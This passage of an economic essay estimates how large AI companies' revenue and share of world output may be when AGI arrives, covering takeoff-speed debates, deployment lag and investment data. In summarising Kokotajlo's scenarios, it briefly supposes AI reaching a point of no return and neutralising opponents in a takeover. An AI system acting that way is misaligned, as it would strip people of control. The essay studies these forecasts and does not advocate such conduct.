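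The forecasters now focused on a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Five of the six methods behind these forecasts do not use revenue directly. They either extend trends, such as AI's research judgement or the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, or use a simple model of AI improving itself. The sixth keeps the August model and its settings, including revenue as one of three ways of setting the automated coder milestone, and selects the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The forecasters announced no change to the revenue method.

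In the latest figures, however, Anthropic's run-rate growth slowed sharply, to a pace of about 2.4-fold a year between July and October, while METR's estimate suggested that the company's research was accelerating. If both are right, the leading company could be smaller at AGI than the August fit implies.

Suppose AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2027. If Anthropic is still the leader and keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from October's $81 billion, its annualized revenue will be about $225 billion, or 0.2% of world output. If it grows five- to sevenfold a year, its revenue will be $530 billion to $780 billion, or 0.5% to 0.7%. Including OpenAI, assuming it stays the same size relative to Anthropic, raises the overall range to 0.3% to 1.1%. These shares are below Greenblatt's 1.8% and Erdil's 18%, which assume that employers have already handed remote work to AI.

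The date of AGI is still disputed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If AI that can do all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2028, the same growth rates put Anthropic alone at between 0.5% and 5% of world output.

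## Whether AGI could arrive before AI changes growth

The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could automate its developers' own research while those developers earn only around 1% of world output. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that AI would be transforming the world economy before anyone built the most powerful systems, which suggests that the companies selling it would be very large by then. But Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the decisive moment might come before economic growth changed at all.

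### Measuring takeoff by world output

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than ordinary growth. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He would have called Christiano's version moderate.

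Christiano meant the gap between four years and one to be larger than any in history. AI Impacts checked one set of estimates and found two exceptions around the time of the agricultural revolution, when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded that his claim looked wrong but distrusted the data, which rest on rough estimates of ancient populations.

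Measured output can also miss large improvements in AI. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a statistician's fixed basket ten times cheaper and doesn't affect the rest. The basket's cost falls from $100 to $55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes those goods ten thousand times cheaper, the cost falls to about $50, and the same money buys only about 10% more than in the first case.

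Christiano's definition implies a size for the AI industry. He worked through the simplest case in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post expressing doubt that AI would affect GDP much until just before it became transformative. In the simplest case, AI replaces people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output at 100 and triples AI output every year.

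| Year | AI output | Total output | AI's share | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 1.2% | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 3.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 75% | 100% |

The economy first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. It grows by a factor of 1.98 over the previous four years, and any normal growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output, and the economy would have grown by about 50% in the four years before. The takeoff therefore counts as fast if AI output grows by more than about threefold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in 2025 and somewhat more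 slowly in the autumn of 2026.

AGI could arrive in any year in the table. AI that can do all cognitive work might exist in year 1, when AI produces 3.6% of output, and employers might then take several years to adopt it. That would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. So he could be right about world output even if AI companies are small when AGI arrives.

### Why Christiano expected weaker AI to be valuable

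Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would probably build slightly worse AI first, and it would still be extremely valuable. If the strongest systems could make the economy grow by 100% a year, the ones before them might make it grow by 50%, and he expected years to pass between the two. He also thought that AI powerful enough to speed up growth would bring large military advantages, giving governments a reason to buy it too.

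In the usual version of this view, AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. That amount would be at or above the top of Larsen's range.

But a stronger system could replace a weaker one before many people buy it. A hospital might need three years to reorganise its work around an AI assistant. If AGI arrives ten months after the assistant, the hospital will barely have started, whereas a ten-year gap would give the assistant's developer plenty of time to grow. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the gap between useful AI and AGI is long compared with the time customers take to adopt AI.

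Revenue so far gives his view some support. When large general-purpose models were earning about $1 billion a year, one defender of slow takeoff proposed a test. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will have less economic impact beforehand, but they rarely say how much less, so the defender spread their prediction evenly over the six tenfold ranges of annual revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since passed $100 billion, which eliminates four of the six ranges. By this test, someone who began with equal confidence in both views should now be 75% confident in a slow takeoff.

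A critic replied that believing in a fast takeoff implies nothing about sales of today's language models, because AGI may need a different design. The critic compared this belief to conservation of energy, which is true but can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. The defender answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least think weaker AI won't transform the world first, which puts some limit on weaker AI's revenue.

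The test is most useful against the idea that a small group could build AGI before AI had earned much money. It is little use against Kokotajlo's view, because his scenario has the leading company earning tens of billions of dollars when AI takes over its coding. Revenue of $100 billion fits both his view and Christiano's, and we can't infer from it whether the industry will be earning $500 billion or $10 trillion when AGI arrives.

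In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he expected most fast takeoffs to fall close to the boundary with slow ones. Several things could still slow the takeoff, such as tasks that AI needs human help with or a shortage of computers for experiments. But he also saw a way for AI progress to speed up before AI had much effect on the wider economy.

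Christiano thought it plausible that only millions of people, or AI systems doing the work of millions, would be working on AI when it became transformative. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, progress could accelerate once AI did as much work as millions of people, long before it did as much as billions. For example, if five million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers worked on AI at the average wage, and labour received half of world output, their work would be worth 0.07% of world output. Christiano expected wages in AI to be at least ten and perhaps a hundred times the typical wage, which would raise the figure to between 0.7% and 7%.

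Even so, he thought the economy would probably adjust too slowly for AI companies to receive a large fraction of GDP before transformative AI. He didn't give a number, but this expectation is much lower than tens of trillions of dollars. He thought the size of AI revenue before that point was probably the biggest open question in the dispute. In a more recent discussion, one participant expected AI revenue to pass $1 trillion before AI could easily take over the world and thought $10 trillion was plausible, but believed Christiano no longer expected it to get that high.

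### Why Kokotajlo expected growth to come later

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argued that forecasters should care mainly about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this point and faster growth, but each requires particular capabilities and follows them after some delay. The two would arrive together only if the capabilities were closely related and the delays similar, and he thought anyone who expected this needed to argue for it.

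Kokotajlo listed nine kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes before AI speeds up economic growth, and cost matters in some of them. AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can automate ordinary jobs, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI strategist. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, so a political or military takeover could be quicker. In another scenario, rival superpowers keep most of their best AI research off the market, so growth does not speed up although it could.

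His historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. This is good evidence that power can shift long before growth does. It is weaker evidence about the size of AI companies, because frontier AI requires enormous amounts of capital, and developers raise much of it by showing investors that sales are growing.

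Kokotajlo also described a case in which AI passes the point of no return during a takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's definition. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and, with a leading technology company, builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but far too expensive to replace most workers, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The developer might have sold very little by the point of no return.

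He therefore proposed judging takeoff by conditions just before the point of no return. Takeoff would count as slow if, at that time, people could learn from smaller failures, many were already alarmed, several groups had advanced AI of different kinds, and the world was visibly changing. These conditions are harder to measure than GDP, but he preferred a vaguer definition based on them because he thought GDP was the wrong thing to measure.

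One objection was that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and AI that capable might well be able to do something decisive too. He accepted that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than GDP. Anthropic alone is now worth well over $1 trillion, so investors have responded to AI long before its share of world output has changed comparably.

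AI companies could become quite large before they changed economic growth by much. Kokotajlo later said that by faster growth he meant something like 9% a year or more. Suppose AI revenue triples over a year, every extra dollar is new output, and the rest of the economy grows by 3%. If AI companies begin the year with a share *s* of world output, world output grows by 2*s* + 3% × (1 − *s*) that year. The table shows the starting share they would need for faster growth if AI revenue triples, and if it grows 2.4-fold, its recent pace.

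| World growth that year | Share needed if AI revenue triples | Share needed if it grows 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 9% | 3% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 49% | 71% |

AI companies could therefore earn about $3 trillion a year before growth reached Kokotajlo's threshold. They could be larger if customers were mostly moving money from human workers to AI, since total output wouldn't rise much until those workers found other jobs. If AI made customers much more productive, and GDP captured the gain, growth would speed up while AI companies were smaller. A new technology can also reduce growth at first, because companies pay to reorganise before they benefit. Some economists think this happened with the steam engine and the computer.

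Kokotajlo and Christiano later discussed the essay but did not agree. Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products.

*The first type of transformative AI?*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers a related possibility, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AGI comes before AI has transformed much else. One argument for concentrating on this case is that few people would be paying attention to AI, so those who were could have unusual influence. Forethought does not find the arguments compelling, because today's AI already seems close to the kind that could transform important parts of society, and technology rarely advances in large jumps.

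### Davidson's estimate of the gap

Christiano's argument depends on how long very useful AI exists before AGI. Tom Davidson estimated this period in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made this a priority. It also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks.

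Davidson assumed that enough computing power would have been sufficient to train AGI even with the methods of 2020, and that better software simply reduces the amount needed. He combined the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on training.

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of tasks, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation that assumes AI doesn't speed up this growth, effective compute in the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

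Davidson then added the effects of automation. As AI takes over more research tasks, software and chips improve faster. Automation also raises GDP, which leaves more money to spend on training models that can automate still more. This feedback is limited because each further improvement requires more research than the last, and because tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
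|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With automation speeding up research and investment | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 4 |
| Median if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The gap varied widely around that three-year median. It was under 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and over 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, partly because the simulation ignored delays in training and using AI. His median stayed at three years, but the range between his 10th and 90th percentiles widened, running from about four months to 20 years.

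He also estimated what the AI would be worth. Workers received about half of world GDP, which was about $100 trillion. Doing 20% of their work would therefore be worth about $10 trillion a year, or a tenth of world output, but only if employers used AI wherever it was profitable. If AI companies received a tenth of that value, as Greenblatt assumed, their revenue would be $1 trillion a year. Automated tasks also tend to become cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, which could lower the figure further.

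On the same basis, each 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. The $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026 corresponds to 0.2% of tasks if they receive the full value of the work, or 2% if they receive a tenth. AI may already be able to do much more, because these figures count only the work customers have bought.

If employers are slow to adopt AI, they may have automated few cognitive tasks by the time it can do all of them. For example, if they automate each task three years after AI becomes able to do it, and AI takes three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, employers will have automated only 20% by then. If AI takes one year instead, they will have automated less than 20%. If it takes ten years, they will have automated most of them.

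Davidson found that the gap tends to be shorter if AGI is easier to build, because developers then need less additional effective compute and can still increase it quickly by devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to one training run. His median year for AGI was 2043. If AGI instead arrives before 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects, the gap would probably be shorter under his model, and AI companies would have less time to grow.

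### How deployment lag changes the share

Suppose AI companies would earn revenue *V* once employers had fully adopted AGI, and actual revenue runs *L* years behind what AI can do. If revenue triples every year, it is *V* / 3^*L* when AGI arrives. The table uses the two targets for remote work from Erdil and Greenblatt as *V*, and starts from revenue of $105 billion in August 2026.

| Lag | Revenue at AGI if *V* is $20 trillion | Revenue at AGI if *V* is $2 trillion |
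|---|---|---|
| One year | $6.7 trillion, 6% of world output (mid-2030) | $670 billion, 0.6% (spring 2028) |
| Three years | $740 billion, 0.7% (mid-2028) | $74 billion, 0.07% (already passed in 2026) |
| Five years | $82 billion, 0.07% (already passed in 2026) | $8 billion, 0.007% (already passed in 2025) |

Two extra years of lag reduce the share ninefold, almost as much as the difference between Erdil's and Greenblatt's assumptions about who receives the money. The lag matters more when revenue grows faster. At 2.4-fold annual growth instead, a three-year lag reduces revenue by a factor of 14 rather than 27, and the shares in the middle row rise to 1.3% and 0.13%.

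The entries marked "already passed" would mean that AGI already exists and customers have yet to catch up. Anyone who thinks AGI does not exist yet must change one of the assumptions. With revenue now at about $131 billion and tripling each year, the lag must then be under two and a half years if *V* is $2 trillion, or under about four and a half years if it is $20 trillion. A forecaster who expects a very long lag must also expect slower growth or a much larger eventual market.

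The lag could also change. If adoption speeds up as AI becomes able to take over whole jobs, revenue will catch up with capability, and the share at AGI will be higher than in the table.

Law and internal politics could keep the lag long in some industries, whatever AI can do. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* describes the economist's view that AI will transform media production, but that media is perhaps 2% of world GDP. Large productivity gains would require AI to change bigger industries, and Dourado thinks bottlenecks there could keep overall growth low however good the models become. If he is right, AI companies could have almost all of the media market when AGI arrives and still have a small share of world output.

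### Adoption and internal use

Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 essay that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, but that AI would not yet have added to GDP growth. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that chatbots already had billions of users and that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. He had also expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did.

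Sales are a better guide to economic adoption than the number of users, since many people use chatbots free or for small tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose by $75 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If all of that was new output, it equalled 0.07% of world output, or 0.24% of US GDP. These figures exclude the effect of building data centres. Judged by AI sales alone, Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction was therefore close to right, even though those sales grew very fast.

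Adoption has also been uneven. Anthropic's existing customers have sharply increased their spending, which shows that some employers can expand their use of AI quickly, but the company depends heavily on a few of these customers. A one-year lag may be realistic for software companies that already use coding agents, while a lag of three or five years is more plausible for employers that have barely started using AI.

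AI developers can use their own models almost immediately. They don't have to find customers, negotiate contracts or wait for a regulator, and their researchers already know how the models work. This may be why Anthropic's research seemed to be accelerating in late 2026 while its revenue growth slowed, although the slowdown could have other causes.

A developer could widen the difference by keeping its strongest model to itself. If revenue would otherwise triple every year, selling each generation six months late would reduce revenue at any given time by a factor of about 1.7. The loss could be larger, because customers tend to buy the newest models and could switch to a rival that released its best one sooner. Selling only to a few trusted customers would reduce the loss if those customers were the ones who paid the most.

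Keeping the best AI off the market for years would be much harder. Without sales from its newest models, Anthropic would need investors or a government to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario is therefore more plausible for a state-funded project, or for the last few months before AGI, than for a private company over several years.

Revenue would be a poor measure of a developer that used most of its AI on its own research. When Anthropic's models do research for Anthropic, nobody records a sale, although buying the same help from another company would add to that company's sales. The defender of slow takeoff who proposed the revenue test suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more robust measure, particularly if large technology companies reinvest most of what their AI produces.

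## Inferring AI's future share from data-centre investment

A developer that uses most of its AI for its own research records few sales, but somebody still has to buy the computers. Companies order data centres well before they earn anything from them, so this spending is evidence of how much they expect to earn from AI. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, used it to estimate AI's future share of the US economy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts that share at 8% to 39% by 2030.

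That is far above the roughly 1% of world output that the AI Futures Project's dates suggest. Much of the difference comes from using a different definition of AI and from dividing by the US economy instead of the world's.

### What five companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The table gives the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

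| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

Investment in telecoms peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, so the forecast for 2026 is well above that peak.

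The spending figures up to 2025 come from company accounts. For 2026, four of the companies had published forecasts, and Wachter and Wachter used analysts' estimates for Microsoft. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and recent growth. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft had $197 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres. That was more than twice the amount nine months earlier. The estimate of future spending in 2027 makes up 44% of the total for 2024 to 2027.

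The percentages in the table are not AI's share of GDP, because the companies report worldwide spending and much of the equipment comes from abroad. Buying an imported chip raises US investment and US imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US GDP that year. PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* reports that US imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings has risen by about $16 billion. Capital expenditure also leaves out much of what companies spend on AI. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) describes how researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis count software and research separately from equipment and construction.

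### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In both sectors, output depends on capital and productivity:

*Y* = *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α

*Y* is output per year, *K* is the value of the sector's equipment and buildings, and *z* is productivity, which here includes labour. α is the fraction of output that pays for capital, which they set at one third. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%, so each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before.

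Companies that want to make money keep buying capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself. The calculation assumes that investors require a return of 15% a year after inflation, and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. The last dollar of capital must therefore earn 40 cents a year. If productivity rises, capital earns more than that, and companies buy more until the return on the last dollar falls back to 40 cents. The effect on the amount of capital is

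*K*(after) / *K*(before) = *m* × (Ω(after) / Ω(before))^(1/(1−α)),

where *m* is the factor by which productivity has risen. Ω allows for the future. If companies think another jump of the same size has a chance *p* of coming next year, they hold some extra capital in case it does, and Ω = 1 − *p* + *p* × *m*^(1−α). If that chance stays the same, the two Ω terms cancel, and capital rises by the same factor as productivity. The required return cancels too, which helps because nobody knows exactly what return these companies demand.

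The estimate of *m* starts from 2022. If the $155 billion spent that year only replaced the quarter of the equipment that wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of capital. Suppose productivity then jumps. In the first year companies increase their capital to *m* × $620 billion and replace what wears out, and in the next three years they only replace what wears out. In billions of dollars, they spend

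620 × (*m* − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25*m*).

Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives *m* = 2.69. So unless the companies are wasting money, their AI capital must have become about 2.7 times as productive. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter stressed that this number applies only to the AI sector. She thought it was fairly common for one listed company to become three times as productive, but unusual for several very large ones to do so together.

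### Three scenarios

Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7-fold jump a boom, and it is the only one they infer from spending. They then suppose a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. In the "moderate" scenario neither happens, in the "transformative" scenario one does, and in the "singularity" scenario both do.

| Scenario | Probability | AI output per year | AI's share of the US economy | Extra GDP from AI | Later capital expenditure per year |
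|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first boom | | $0.7 trillion | 3.1% | | $155 billion |
| Moderate | 25% | $2.0 trillion | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 50% | $5.5 trillion | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 25% | $14.8 trillion | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The average share, weighted by these probabilities, is 21%. The Wachters chose the 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, not as an estimate. Teddy Downey, who interviewed Jessica Wachter for The Capitol Forum, wondered whether about 30% would be more realistic. With a 30% chance in each year, the moderate scenario becomes the most likely, at 49%, and the average share falls to 15%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as extreme cases.

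Even the moderate scenario adds far more to growth than economists usually expect when they estimate AI's effects task by task. But investors in this scenario would be disappointed. Capital expenditure would fall by 60%, from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year, because companies would only be replacing old equipment.

#### Two figures for the same scenario

The paper's abstract gives 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030 in the singularity scenario, while the introduction gives about 40. The Wachters don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from construction delays. They calculate the 58 points as if companies had already added all the capital they want. Elsewhere, they assume that each year from 2029, companies close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. If booms arrive in 2029 and 2030, much of the construction will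 be unfinished in 2030.

That rule gives extra growth of 39 to 41 points by 2030, which matches the introduction, and an AI share of about 30%. The 58 points and the 39% share therefore describe the economy several years after 2030. The same rule gives an AI share in 2030 of about 9% in the moderate scenario and 16% to 19% in the transformative one.

All these shares are also calculated with the rest of the economy at its original size. Wachter and Wachter expect ordinary growth of about 19% over the same seven years. If the rest of the economy grows by that much, the range falls from 8%–39% to 7%–35%.

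#### Where AGI would fit

The model does not include AGI, and its "singularity" scenario only means two further booms. Wachter and Wachter do compare their scenarios with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. By their calculation, reaching that output would take about three more booms after 2027, one more than in the singularity scenario. AI would then produce about 69% of the model's economy. Like Erdil's forecast, this assumes AI labour earns as much as human labour.

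If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, it comes before either of the later booms. AI's share in the model would then be about 8%, even if AGI goes on to cause both.

### What counts as AI

The model's AI sector already produces 3% of US output before the first boom, because the model counts all the capital of the five companies, including Amazon's warehouses, and assumes that each dollar of it produces $1.20 a year. AI developers produced far less than this in 2022, when OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million. The rise from 3% to 8% is closer to what AI itself adds in the moderate scenario.

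The $1.20 figure depends on α, the share of output that capital receives. If the last dollar of capital earns 40 cents and α is one third, output must be $1.20 per dollar of capital. One third is standard for a whole economy, but data centres employ few people, so capital may receive much more of their output. If α is two thirds, AI's share in the moderate scenario falls from 8% to about 4%.

Wachter and Wachter also do not separate the companies that own data centres from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that rent them. Some of the sector's output would go to developers, but the model can't be used to work out how much.

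The percentages also depend on which economy they are measured against. As shares of gross world product, the measure some other forecasts use, the three scenarios come to roughly 1.8%, 5% and 12%. The moderate scenario's 1.8% happens to equal Greenblatt's share for full automation of remote work, although his figure covers only what AI companies earn.

A simpler calculation from the spending data doesn't require α or any future booms. If a quarter of the five companies' capital wears out each year, their spending adds up to $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027. At 40 cents per dollar of capital, it would have to earn $865 billion a year, or 0.8% of world output. *The biggest bet in history*, a post on LessWrong, gives $480 billion to $500 billion a year, or about 0.45% of world output, if investors accept an 8% return and equipment loses only 15% of its value annually.

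The generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, so its revenue would have to grow about threefold to fivefold to reach these levels. Some of the money can come from advertising and ordinary cloud services, which the five companies also use their computers to sell. But customers' payments must also cover electricity and staff. This calculation gives the income that the owners need, which may differ from what they will get.

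### Whether the companies could be wrong

Investment reveals what managers believe, and they may be mistaken. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the paper assumes the companies invest rationally. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter accept that if managers are too optimistic, 2.7 is an upper bound on the true rise in productivity.

The usual precedent for over-investment is the fibre-optic network of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies laid far more cable than customers then needed, though it eventually proved useful. Wachter and Wachter prefer to compare AI with American railways, which grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies later abandoned about 63% of it, but US output per person had nearly tripled in the meantime, so over-building can coincide with real productivity growth.

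Chips wear out much faster than cables or track. If they lose a quarter of their value each year, only about a third of the value of chips bought in 2026 will remain in 2030. An AI company that builds five years too early will have to buy most of its equipment again.

Storm argued in *Russell's Teapot* (April 2026) that AI was a bubble near its peak. He pointed to cash shortages at leading AI companies, a developing price war, risky lending to data centres, and rising energy costs and interest rates. He also expected AI to do little for productivity. Customers have since bought much more AI, but OpenAI's large reported loss in the third quarter fits his concern about cash.

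#### A race between the five

Companies may also spend too much because each hopes to win the whole market. If five companies each build enough to serve the whole market, together they will build far more than customers need. To account for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. They find a large rise in productivity in every case.

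This response doesn't rule out a race. A company that expects to take its rivals' customers needs more capital even if its technology never improves. In 2022 Microsoft accounted for about 15% of the five companies' capital expenditure, so it would need about 6.5 times as much capital to take over everything the five were doing. Its spending implies a smaller increase, of 3.6 times. The last column below shows the same calculation for the others.

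| Company | Productivity rise implied by its spending | Capital needed to take over all five companies' 2022 business |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times | 5 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times | 6.5 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times | 31 times |

Each of the five is building less than it would need to replace the other four, so a pure race with no rise in productivity could in principle explain all of the spending. That is implausible because AI revenue has grown quickly, but a race could still explain a substantial part of the spending.

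There are also reasons to think 2.7 is too low. Managers may be cautious, and companies with market power invest less than competitive ones would. The five-company total also leaves out xAI and specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave. Including such companies would raise the total to $843 billion in 2026 and $1,223 billion in 2027, according to Wachter and Wachter's slides.

### How far the shares move

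The table shows how AI's share changes under other assumptions. The first two rows come from Wachter and Wachter, and the others use their formulas with different inputs.

| Assumption | Size of each boom | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.7 times | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| AI equipment loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 times | 8% | 17% | 31% |
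| Capital receives two thirds of AI output | 2.7 times | 4% | 11% | 24% |
| Capital grows with actual spending, reaching $2.16 trillion in 2027 | 3.5 times | 10% | 28% | 58% |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 times | 6% | 23% | 57% |
| Companies already expected a 50% chance of another boom | 1.9 times | 6% | 10% | 18% |

The moderate share stays between 4% and 10%, but the singularity share varies from 18% to 58%. Each later boom is a copy of the first, so any error in the first compounds.

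The last row is perhaps the most important. The main version treats all spending up to 2027 as a response to a boom that has already happened, but companies are probably also building for better AI that they hope will exist by 2029. If they already thought there was an even chance of another boom the following year, the Ω terms no longer cancel, and a 1.9-fold rise in productivity is enough to explain the same capital. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that anticipation would lower their estimate, but only "somewhat".

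### Power, chips and customers

The capital in the singularity scenario would eventually be worth $12.8 trillion. At Wachter and Wachter's working figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1,020 gigawatts of data centres. The United States uses an average of just under 500 gigawatts of electricity. The moderate scenario needs 141 gigawatts and the transformative one 380. Downey raised electricity, scarce memory chips and public opposition to data centres with Jessica Wachter, who replied that such disappointments would probably lead to the moderate scenario.

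Slower construction makes little difference in the model. If companies close a sixth of the gap each year instead of a third, the singularity share in 2030 falls from about 30% to 28%. The drop is small because a boom in the model immediately makes existing equipment more productive, raising AI output by 93% before anyone installs a new chip. A software improvement could have this effect if customers were ready for it. If hospitals and banks need years to reorganise, most of the 93% increase would also be delayed.

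The model also adds AI output to the rest of the economy at fixed prices. In the singularity scenario, AI output rises about twentyfold, and customers buy all of it without the price falling. That is unlikely if AI is most useful alongside things that remain scarce, such as skilled manual work or laboratory time. If the price fell by three quarters, the $14.8 trillion of AI output would be worth $3.7 trillion, and AI's share of the economy would be 14% instead of 39%. Assuming fixed prices is less of a problem in the moderate scenario, because managers presumably considered future prices when they decided how much to spend.

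Finally, the model assigns all the gains to the AI sector. Jessica Wachter agreed with a questioner at The Capitol Forum that this underestimates GDP, because cheaper AI would also make other companies more productive. It probably overestimates AI's share, because those companies' gains would make the rest of the economy larger.

### What share prices can reveal

Share prices differ between companies, whereas the interest rate is the same for everyone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that if investors expected AGI, they should pay more for shares in companies that own it or supply what it needs, and less for shares in companies it would replace. A widening gap between the two groups' share prices would therefore be evidence that investors expect AI companies to take a larger share of profits.

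Wachter and Wachter use prices in the broader stock market to estimate how often AI booms will happen after 2030. In May 2026, annual dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were about 1.06% of its price. They assume that investors want a real return of about 8% a year, so the other seven percentage points must come from dividend growth. They attribute all this growth to AI booms that each raise productivity by 169%, which implies about a 4% chance of a boom each year.

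The 8% required return is uncertain, and so is the 4%. The 8% includes a 5% reward for the risk of holding shares. With a 3% reward, the chance of a boom falls below 3% a year. Attributing the whole stock market's dividend growth to AI also seems questionable.

The 4% matters most to people who expect AGI in the 2040s, as Erdil does. In simulations that start from the moderate scenario, AI's share rises to about 20% by 2050 on average. But in 44% of those simulations, no boom happens between 2030 and 2050, and the share stays at 8%.

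The value of a single developer is more direct evidence. If Anthropic's investors require a 15% annual return, its early-December value of $1.66 trillion must grow to about $2.9 trillion in four years, assuming it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If large technology companies are then worth five times their revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $580 billion, or 0.5% of world output. At ten times revenue, it would need half as much.

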